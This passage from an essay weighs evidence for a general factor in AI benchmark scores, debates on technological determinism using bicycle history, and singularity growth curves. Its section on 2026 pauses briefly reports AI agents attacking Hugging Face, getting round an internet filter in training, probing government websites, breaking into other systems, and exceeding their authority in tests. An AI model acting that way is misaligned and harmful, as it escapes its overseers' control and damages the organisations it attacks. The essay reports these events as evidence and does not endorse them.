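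In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a general factor, *g*. The research organisation Epoch AI found the same pattern in AI models' results on benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use. It calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which equal 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test thus predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

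Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a school with pupils aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates well with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. A fairer test would compare models of about the same age, and the benchmarks may disagree more in that test.

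Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, goes a step further and uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance between models (the first component), then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component's weights were all positive and fairly even, and it captured about half of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for a battery of human tests.

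The second component was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic (multi-step computer) tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise. Epoch AI had filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the data look somewhat tidier than they are.

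Half of the variance is a lot for one factor to account for, but there are two quite different explanations. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a company that improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve them together. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat a similar, old criticism of *g* in people, that factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the correlations but cannot rule out other causes.

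Epoch AI counts the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, though skills learned from such data could still transfer to other tasks.

The likelihood of a singularity depends a good deal on whether we live in the deep world or the contingent one. In the deep world, a loop that improves AI research would also produce better doctors and lawyers with little extra work. In the contingent world, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", and progress on all fronts continues only as long as the investment does. An intelligence explosion would still be possible there, because designing AI systems could itself be one of the separate skills, and systems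 that excelled at it might take over the work of acquiring the others.

### Two models and one index

Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the way an examination board compares pupils who sat different papers. It gives every model a capability $C$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D$ on the same scale. In simplified form, the expected score is

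$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ is a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

What such an index loses is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that three models take a test of office work and a test of mathematics:

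| Model | Office work | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Y | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Z, an older model | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |

X scores highest on the office test, Y scores highest on the mathematics test, and the two tie on the average. X leads by 57 to 47 if office work counts double, and Y leads by 53 to 43 if mathematics does. Z comes last under any weighting. The average therefore shows that both newer models are better than the old one, but not that X and Y are good at different things. Choosing the weights is a small example of the value judgement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. Epoch AI's index is more sophisticated than an average, but any single number has the same problem. That index's correlation with its component benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, so it is a rather poor guide to some tasks.

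The lost information could matter for an intelligence explosion. If building better AI depends mainly on long stretches of computer work, X would speed up that process more than Y, even though they have the same index value.

The units of such an index are also a problem. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI itself calls an index value an abstract number and translates it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Chalmers's thesis that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design capacity requires more than a ranking, because "10 per cent more intelligent" means nothing on a scale with arbitrary intervals. To test the thesis,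 researchers would need a quantity with a natural unit, such as the months of work it takes to produce the next system.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking intelligent beings on a single scale. It also argues that if AI's abilities are distributed in ways that seem strange to people, even the most capable system will sometimes fail at an obvious task. Such failures therefore do not prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and a brilliant score on an IQ test does not prove that it can do anything else.

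### Whether "AI" names an object

Even a perfect measure of intelligence would leave open what "AI" refers to. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how people came to accept AI as a thing when they argue about almost everything else about it. She uses the philosopher of science Helen Verran's phrase "hardening of the categories" to describe practices that turn a loose grouping into something solid. This has happened to AI, a name that now covers programs for predicting the shapes of proteins, recommending films and producing conversation. Suchman finds the same hardening within AI's techniques. For example, an image classifier assigns every picture one of the labels its makers gave it.

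A stable name helps people who raise money attract investment to "AI" as such. Suchman argues that controversy does not weaken the name, because two people who argue about whether AI will destroy or create jobs already agree that AI is a single thing and that it acts. She therefore charges that critics who attack AI without questioning the category help to keep it uncontroversial. On this view, campaigners against "AI in policing" may make the technology sound powerful when the local police station is only using a list of past burglaries and a map. Suchman does not deny that there are techniques that need large amounts of data and computing power, but she wants closer attention to where they are, whose politics they involve and what effects they have.

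Suchman's advice is hard to follow consistently. *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, published on the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), an association for STS scholars, counts about 329 conference papers on AI. It acknowledges her warning and admits that counting risks the mistake she describes, but goes ahead because the papers formed real patterns, such as a shared interest in surveillance. That seems reasonable. Gardeners can count weeds even though "weed" is not a botanical category either. The trouble starts when somebody attributes shared aims to everything under the label. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) treats AI in this spirit as a mobilising political concept, and examines how influential technology commentators use it in public.

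The best reply to Suchman is that part of AI has become more like a single object. Translation, transcription and image recognition once required separate programs, and one general-purpose model can now do all of them. "GPT-5" comes much closer than "AI" to naming one thing, at least until each customer adds its own data and rules. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion can therefore name a particular system instead of "AI" without weakening the prediction.

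### AGI as a research goal

All three authors of *Unsocial Intelligence* joined thirteen other researchers to address AI engineers directly. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, named six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- *Illusion of Consensus.* People use the same word and suppose that they share a goal.
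- *Supercharging Bad Science.* Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can refute, as when researchers describe a model that links objects to their visual context as having "imagination".
- *Presuming Value-Neutrality.* Researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- *Goal Lottery.* Money, luck or circumstance selects goals that have too little scientific, engineering or social merit. The pursuit of top benchmark scores is one example.
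- *Generality Debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Machine-learning researchers use "generality" in at least eight senses, from variety of tasks to performance that surprises people.
- *Normalized Exclusion.* Communities and disciplines have no say in setting the goals of systems that will supposedly serve or replace them.

The illusion of consensus about what AGI means can occur within one company. Press reports in December 2024 suggested that OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

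Blili-Hamelin and colleagues first recommend specificity, meaning goals stated precisely enough for outsiders to judge whether they are worthwhile. They also want many goals instead of one, and more people involved in choosing them. Kaufmann's call for specificity concerns the settings that social scientists should study, but the two kinds are compatible. For example, the goal of detecting sepsis two hours earlier on a particular ward would satisfy both.

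Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the objection that a better definition of AGI could avoid the traps. They credit Morris and her colleagues with avoiding some of them and say they cannot rule out further improvements. But they think AGI attracts people because it promises one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

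These are reasons for choosing other goals, but they don't show whether AI companies will achieve AGI. Researchers can reach a badly defined goal, or build something powerful on the way to it. And if nobody can define AGI, sceptics can't sensibly predict that it will never arrive. The Goal Lottery bears more directly on the singularity claim, because if incentives and luck did as much as scientific merit to make AGI the field's goal, researchers with different incentives might have built quite different machines.

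## Whether technology develops by its own logic

If other incentives could have led AI researchers to build different machines, the AI of 2026 is one of several technologies that people might have had. Strong technological determinists deny this because they think each invention makes the next one possible and somebody eventually builds it. Forecasters who call the singularity inevitable rely on a similar argument. But one can reject strong determinism without believing that people can steer technology wherever they like. Historians and sociologists have defended several positions in between, and the bicycle, which they have argued over for forty years, helps show how these positions differ.

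### Four accounts of the bicycle

The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose pedals turned a huge front wheel directly. A bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals, but a stone in the road could throw him head first over the handlebars. By the end of the century most cyclists rode the safety bicycle, which has two low wheels, a chain that drives the rear one, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

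A strong determinist would say this outcome followed from the engineering. A chain running from a large cog to a small one turns a low wheel several times for each turn of the pedals, so the dangerous high wheel lost its purpose once manufacturers could make good chains. Riders then had to adapt their clothes and habits. Karl Marx made the most famous statement of this kind when he remarked that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate.

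The American historian Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, rejects determinism but takes its better versions seriously, including Lynn White's account of medieval farming. Peasants who moved north from Italy found wet, heavy soil, which called for a wheeled plough and eight oxen to pull it. Few peasants owned eight oxen, so they pooled their animals and land, a village council organised the ploughing, and the manor grew out of these arrangements. White gives a reason for each step, which makes his argument much better than Marx's remark. But it mainly explains how the plough changed village life. A strong determinist must also explain why technology developed as it did, and White's account starts with the soil rather than with technology.

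Weak determinists accept that riders and manufacturers influenced the bicycle, and claim only that the bicycle influenced people more. This is easier to believe than strong determinism, but harder to test because nobody has a unit for comparing the two influences. For example, women's wish to cycle affected the design of the frame, and the frame affected where women could go.

According to Hughes's theory of technological momentum, a young technology is open to social influence, but as people invest money, skills and careers in it, it becomes harder to redirect and begins to shape its surroundings. A bicycle maker could try almost any design in 1880, but by 1900 factories had the tools for diamond frames, shops stocked chains and tyres to fit them, and mechanics knew how to repair them. Hughes found similar resistance to change when he studied Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass around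 1910. Sperry could seldom find an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested heavily, so he often had to set up a new company to make a new device.

Technological momentum limits how a technology can develop without making its course inevitable. *Momentum*, a text on Hughes's idea, holds that technology depends on people's choices, but that people are not free to make whatever they please. The blog post *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) draws a similar lesson from Hughes's history of electrification, which took some fifty years. It describes the process as contingent and path-dependent, meaning that early events limited later options, but says historians can still explain it. The mountain bike is an example of change within such limits. In the 1970s, riders in California rebuilt old bicycles to race down dirt tracks.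 They changed a design that had seemed finished, but kept the chain, the air tyres and usually the diamond frame.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker went furthest in rejecting technological determinism. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they adopted a rule from the sociology of science that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist explaining why physicists accepted X-rays, which exist, and why some accepted N-rays, which do not, may not cite the reality of X-rays in the first case and prejudice in the second. Applied to machines, the rule means that researchers cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked better. They have to ask for whom it worked better, and for what purpose.

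The course notes *The Social Construction* say that the high-wheeler's early riders were well-off young men who cared about sport and speed, while many people thought it improper for women, who had to ride tricycles instead. Some groups saw the machine as thrilling and others saw it as dangerous, a difference Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. It ends in closure, when the groups involved stop seeing a problem. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, summarises their case that closure on the safety bicycle took nineteen years and that the crucial groups were women, elderly men and racing cyclists. A problem can also disappear because people redefine it. The air tyre was first a solution to the vibration of low-wheeled bicycles. Racers did not mind the vibration, but they accepted the tyre when it turned out to be fast.

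The cycling historian Nick Clayton later disputed much of this history, so the details are less secure than the many retellings suggest. Even as Pinch and Bijker tell the story, interpretation explains only part of the outcome. Racing cyclists could not keep laughing at the air tyre while they were losing to riders who used it. People's interpretations made speed the measure of a good tyre, but the races then showed which tyre was faster.

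### Winner's two targets

The political theorist Langdon Winner has criticised both sides. He published *Autonomous Technology*, subtitled "Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought", in 1977 (Monoskop, *Langdon Winner*). In it, he argued that technology can escape control through the accumulation of ordinary decisions, without machines having a will of their own. Inventions have consequences that nobody chose, and people adjust to them without debating them. Technologies also create new needs. American cycling clubs, for example, campaigned in the 1880s and 1890s for smooth roads, which cars later took over. Finally, people adapt their goals to the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a school may begin to teach whatever its tests can measure.

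Winner argues that the scientist's real fault in *Frankenstein* was to abandon his creature after making it. Winner did not conclude that people are helpless. The summary of his 2020 prize speech in *Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021) quotes him as saying that a society which hopes to control its own development "must confront each significant set of technological possibilities with scrupulous care".

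In 1993 Winner attacked the constructivists. AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* notes that the article grew out of a presidential speech, and Winner had reason to feel addressed: Pinch and Bijker had called the philosophy of technology "rather disappointing" and suspended judgement on it until philosophers proposed more realistic models. A black box is a device that people use without knowing what goes on inside. Winner granted that sociologists had opened it, but made four complaints about what they found:

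- They explain how a technology came about and then lose interest in its consequences. A history of the safety bicycle can end in the year when large numbers of people start to ride it.
- They study the groups that took part in shaping the design, and so overlook those who had no say, such as people too poor to buy a bicycle or pedestrians whom cyclists knocked down.
- They describe negotiations between groups but not the deeper conditions, such as why some young men had money and free afternoons and others worked in the factory.
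- They take no position on whether the result was good or bad.

The same writer warned about runaway technology and attacked the people who deny that technology runs away. Both works are about power. Proving that the bicycle might have looked different in 1880 is of little use to people who have to live with the roads of 1910, and if researchers stop there, they leave control of those roads to whoever built them.

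Winner's second and third complaints have held up well. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, agree that the original theory gives the wider context a minor role and leaves differences in power between groups largely invisible. They add that the theory's founders accepted this criticism and joined in it. The complaints also apply to some constructivists more than others. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, separates strong constructivism from a mild form and from actor-network theory. Strong constructivists attribute even a machine's apparent effects to people's interpretations, while mild constructivists hold only that social factors shape technology, and can accept that a finished road constrains people whatever they think of it.

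Recent work pays more attention to money and power. In *Creating a Language of and for Sociotechnical Change*, Ananny and Hudson (2024) still hold that all systems "might have been otherwise", a phrase they take from Bijker and John Law. But the collection they introduce includes constructivist studies that found something very like competitive pressure. Research inside companies examines how venture capital affects what those companies develop and how fast. Another study describes a United Nations refugee agency whose search for outside funding changed its priorities.

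### Other visions of the machine

Critics of the singularity have argued both that technology belongs to society and that it could have taken another path. The systems theorist Wolfgang Hofkirchner makes the first argument in a critique of visions of a post-human future, in which he identifies three fallacies. The reductionist fallacy is to treat human beings as machines, which implies that social problems need only technical solutions and that people should adapt to the machinery. The projectionist fallacy is to attribute human qualities, such as emotions or even souls, to machines. The third, which he calls disjunctionist, is to separate technology from society. On this view, technology advances too fast for society ever to catch up, and at the singularity machines leave people behind. Hofkirchner uses the philosopher Günther Anders's phrase "hubristic humility" for this last vision, because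 it is arrogant to believe that one can build a superior being and self-abasing to want to.

The list is useful because singularity forecasts often combine ideas from it that do not fit together well. For example, if human beings are machines, it is hard to see why technology should be a separate realm with its own course. The list is weaker as a refutation, because Chalmers's argument from brain emulation may be sound even if Hofkirchner classes its starting point as a fallacy. Hofkirchner concludes that technology will never escape society's control because it exists only within social systems. This does not follow, since a bank run takes place entirely within society and no one controls it. He also expects the internet to help create a "Global Brain" and a united world society, which is itself a forecast of one outcome for everybody.

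Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue in *How AI Fails Us*, published at Harvard, that technology could have taken another path, and still can. They describe the dominant vision of AI as committed to competition with humans, autonomy from human oversight, and centralisation. In their account, the first two lead to the third, because a machine judged by how much it can do alone looks more impressive the fewer people help create it and the more resources go into it. Their example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had about 150 staff. They calculate that this was roughly as much investment per employee as the Soviet planning agency Gosplan directed in 1975.

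According to Siddarth and colleagues, personal computers, search engines and social networks came from a different tradition, whose engineers wanted machines to connect people and extend what they could do. Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968, had set out to augment human intellect rather than reproduce it. Video calls, for example, are very useful even though they do not imitate any human ability. Siddarth and colleagues also praise DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the predictions help medical researchers with work that people do well.

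They have an economic reason for preferring such projects. A machine far below human level at a task replaces no one, and a machine far above it does something people could not do anyway. A machine at about human level is most likely to take a worker's job while adding little to output. If that is right, companies that aim for human parity are aiming at the least productive point on the scale. They also cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on the United States. From 1947 to 1987, new technology created tasks for workers about as fast as it took them away, and labour's share of national income held steady. Over the next thirty years, it took tasks away faster than it created them. The direction of technical change can therefore vary considerably within one country in a single lifetime.

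This is strong evidence against the idea that computing could only have led to autonomous machines. But it is less clear that the two traditions were ever real alternatives. Language models learned to write from the large amount of text that people put online with personal computers and found with search engines, so the tradition of connecting people supplied the training data for machines that imitate them. To judge whether Siddarth and colleagues were right that "we are not locked into this trajectory", one has to know what would happen to a company or country that left it.

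### Dafoe's defence of determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the best answer to this question in 2015. He proposed using "technological determinism", a term used mostly by critics, for a family of claims that give more weight than usual to technology's autonomy or to its power to shape society. A claim can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. For example, someone may think that inventors follow an almost fixed path but that their inventions change little, or that people choose freely what to invent but must then live with enormous consequences.

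Dafoe also thinks that constructivists and determinists can both be right, under different conditions. The most important condition is scale. A researcher who studies English cyclists over nineteen years sees quarrels about skirts, speed and vibration, while one who compares all industrial countries over a century sees that nearly all of them ended up with the same bicycle.

His mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, explains why large scales should look more determined. It does not need inventors to follow a fixed path or machines to want anything:

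1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves to use them, for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military strength than others.
3. Societies with the stronger combinations conquer or outgrow the rest, or frighten them into imitation.
4. In the long run the surviving societies resemble each other in the respects that competition rewards, whatever their members wanted.

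A small invented example shows why time matters so much. Suppose that two countries start out equal, that one adopts a technology and grows by 3 per cent a year, and that the other declines it and grows by 2 per cent. The ratio between them after $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.02}\right)^t$$

After ten years the first country is only 10 per cent richer, a gap its neighbour may accept to keep its way of life. After a hundred years it is about 2.7 times as rich and can afford a much bigger army. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restricted guns and kept foreigners out for two centuries, in peace and isolation. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan was building railways and a modern army.

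Japan's leaders saw the danger and changed course without being conquered. This is probably how competition usually works. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. Most of that technology was invented abroad, so a country's own inventors need not have wanted it. But if leaders act on what they expect, they can be wrong about the danger, and then the pressure comes from their mistaken belief rather than from a rival.

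Dafoe treats his mechanism as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which some environment selects among variants. Constructivism is another case. In Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle, the selecting environment consists of women, elderly men and racers. The bicycle was a favourable example for them because the shape of its frame was unlikely to affect the outcome of a war, so riders' tastes could decide the design. Military competition would have been harder to leave out of a history of the machine gun.

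This defence has limits. Competition rewards whatever is good enough to survive, which may leave many designs open. For example, some countries run their electricity at 50 cycles a second and others at 60, and both groups have survived. A defender must also be able to say beforehand which technology is an advantage, because otherwise "useful" just means whatever the survivors happened to have.

The third limit is that people can change the rules of a competition. In 1933 the French racer Francis Faure broke the world hour record on a recumbent, a bicycle on which the rider lies back and meets less air resistance. The next year the sport's international governing body excluded recumbents from its races, and the slower upright design has dominated those races since. The ban worked because one body controlled entry to the races. No such body governs states, and agreements between them have a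 mixed record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly kept developing them on a huge scale.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies unintentionally tested both views in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from scores for their attempts) for two weeks. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and using its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had got round an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters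 then relayed a report by *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with strong determinism. OpenAI had a more advanced model, a planned release date and rivals close behind. Its managers could have released the model, but the company held it back.

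But the pauses are much weaker evidence against Dafoe's mechanism. At the four-month doubling time that Anthropic estimated for task length, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall behind by about 8 per cent, and one that made none for a year would fall behind by a factor of eight. Competition therefore leaves room for a short pause. A pause may even help a company compete, because a model that attacks other companies' computers could drive away customers and bring in the regulators. OpenAI also kept competing. On 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level of its own scale of cyber risk.

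Anthropic provided the clearest evidence of competitive pressure. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and in February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This rule is close to Dafoe's third step, although Anthropic was acting in anticipation, since no rival had yet driven it out of business for being careful. The condition also implies that a company with a big enough lead can stop without falling behind. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

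Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown and the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" fit neither extreme. Both imply that people can slow the technology down, but that a company would put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone. Amodei's proposed legal speed limits would restrict all AI laboratories at once, as the ban on recumbents did with racing cyclists.

Donald Trump, who as US president had more power than anyone to change the rules, declined to use it. According to the Associated Press, he vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, days after saying that the country was not going to put on the brakes. Constructivists can point out that this was one politician's decision and that another president might have decided differently. Determinists can answer that any president facing a strong rival would have come under the same pressure. But the United States and China agreed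 that same week to hold talks on AI, and a binding agreement between them would remove much of the rivalry on which the determinists' answer depends.

Events that took a few months cannot decide between the constructivists' theory, which is about decisions, and Dafoe's, which is about who survives over decades. A longer refusal would be better evidence. If a leading company or country stopped training the most advanced AI systems for two or three years and kept its position, Dafoe's mechanism would look weak in the case of AI. If it lost customers, staff and influence to others that had continued, the constructivists would have to explain why its freedom to choose had made so little difference.

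## Whether progress follows one curve to a breaking point

A technology that nobody can stop may still advance at a steady pace or slow down. Forecasters who predict a date for the singularity must also claim that progress as a whole follows a regular curve and that the curve will eventually break. Their forecasts depend heavily on what the curve measures. Over some 120 years, forecasters have used coal, computing power, milestones of cosmic history, economic output and the length of computer tasks, and these quantities have not followed the same pattern.

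### Adams and Kurzweil

In *A Law of Acceleration*, Henry Adams measured progress by coal, estimating that the power people obtained from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower for a small sum, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no such statistics for earlier centuries, where he admitted that "theory may assume what it likes". He still concluded that acceleration was as constant as a law of mechanics, and that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

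Five years later, Adams calculated a date in an essay that his brother Brooks first published in 1919, after Henry's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams divided history into phases, each lasting, in years, the square root of the length of the previous one. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about 17 years and the "ethereal" phase about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead went on until 2000, the next two phases would last $\sqrt{400} = 20$ years and $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ years, which gave his fallback date of 2025. He left open whether thought would then come to rest indefinitely or gain control of cosmic forces.

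The method is flawed because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years, instead of 17 years. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, four years before Adams wrote the essay. Burich (1987) argues that historians have misread Adams's mixture of physics and history because they missed his love of paradox, so the flaw may not have bothered him.

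In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000. Fisher and Severini explain that he thinks each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau. In his view, a new technology takes over whenever an old one plateaus, and each new curve is steeper than the last. In computing, for example, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors.

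Energy, Adams's own subject, is a good test of this idea. When coal grew more slowly in the twentieth century, oil, gas and uranium took over, as the cascade requires. But the world used only about ten times as much energy in 2000 as in 1900, whereas doubling every ten years would have meant about a thousand times as much. New technologies can therefore follow one another without keeping up the old rate of growth. Kurzweil can answer that computing, not energy, is now the right measure, but he then needs a reason for choosing it other than its faster growth.

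### Growth that breaks and growth that does not

Exponential growth never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense. A quantity $x$ grows exponentially if it adds a fixed proportion of itself in every unit of time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx, \qquad x(t) = x_0 e^{rt}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting value and $r$ is the growth rate. However large $t$ becomes, $x$ is still finite. A breaking point requires growth that feeds on itself more strongly. If the growth rate is itself proportional to $x$, then

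$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - r x_0 t}$$

and $x$ becomes infinite at $t = 1/(r x_0)$. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. A logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, has a ceiling $M$ instead:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \frac{x}{M}\right)$$

With $x_0 = 1$, $r = 0.05$ and a ceiling of 100, the three curves run as follows:

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
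|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 | 2.54 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 100 | 148 | none | 60 |

After twenty years the exponential and the logistic differ by less than 2 per cent, which is smaller than the error in most historical statistics, so nobody with only those twenty years of data could tell whether growth had a ceiling. The hyperbola is easier to recognise, but most of its growth comes in the last year or two, when a warning would be of little use.

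Kurzweil's law belongs in the exponential column. He adds that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which makes the curve steeper but leaves it finite at every date. The historian Michael Bess reads him differently. Bess, in *Appendix L*, starts from Kurzweil's statement that the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the rate of 2000. The same amount again would take only fourteen years, then seven, and so on, and Bess thinks that this soon becomes absurd. If the intervals keep halving, he is right, because

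$$14 + 7 + 3.5 + \dots = 28$$

and an infinite amount of progress would be complete by 2028. But a rate that doubles every ten years does not halve the intervals for long. It delivers each further twenty years' worth of progress in about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total is never infinite.

Kurzweil can therefore avoid the absurdity, but only by giving up the claim that the curve has a breaking point. His date of 2045 marks a level on a smooth curve. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his expectation that by then people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, and the thirtieth is mathematically no different from the twenty-ninth. The curve doesn't explain why human life should change in kind at a billionfold rather than at a millionfold or a trillionfold, so that claim needs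 a separate argument.

### Modis's ceilings

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected much of the data that Kurzweil used. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that no exponential in nature lasts and that apparent exponentials are the early part of S-curves. When a logistic S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher, and he took this as roughly the point where an observer can tell the two apart. He added that a process still below about 10 per cent of its ceiling is too small to have a serious impact on society. Anything that has already changed society should therefore have at most about a fourteenfold increase left.

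Modis supported this rule with American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a microprocessor. The transistor example counts against him. Personal computers were already changing office work in 1985, when Intel's 386 processor had 275,000 transistors. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, about 11,000 times as many. He also expected the number to grow no more than eightfold after 2012, but Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip of 2021, had 57 billion, more than eighteen times as many as Poulson.

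His forecast of internet use failed in a similar way. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom years over. He put the ceiling at 72 per cent of the population in the United States and 67 per cent in the European Union, and suggested that Europeans might use the internet less because their society is less open to change. Fisher and Severini put current American use at about 92 per cent. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 74 per cent of the world's population was online in 2025, which is above his ceiling for the United States (ITU (2025) gives 71 per cent for 2024). His forecast for poorer countries was less firm, because he expected a second wave of growth there after a lull.

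These failures do not show that growth is exponential. Internet use cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must follow some kind of S-curve, and Modis was wrong only about its height. But the height matters most in an argument about the singularity. Knowing that there is a ceiling rules out little if a forecaster cannot say whether it is twice or ten thousand times the present level.

Modis made a better objection to the graph that Kurzweil opened his argument with. The graph uses Modis's own list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which get closer together towards the present. Modis assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If the change roughly doubles from one milestone to the next, as it does on the exponential fit, the time between them roughly halves. The intervals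 then add up to a finite total, as in Bess's series, so growth that is exponential per milestone is hyperbolic per year and reaches a true breaking point.

On that fit, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. A logistic fit, which matched the past slightly better, put the next milestone in 2033. Modis wrote in 2012 that he could see no candidate for 2009. Later historians may choose deep learning, which won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012, but they are unlikely to find five milestones between 2009 and 2021. Modis also acknowledged that one of his sources came without dates, which he supplied, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was a biology professor's class assignment. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list. He conceded that recent events are easier to remember than remote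 ones, and that this alone might account for the acceleration.

### When research gets harder

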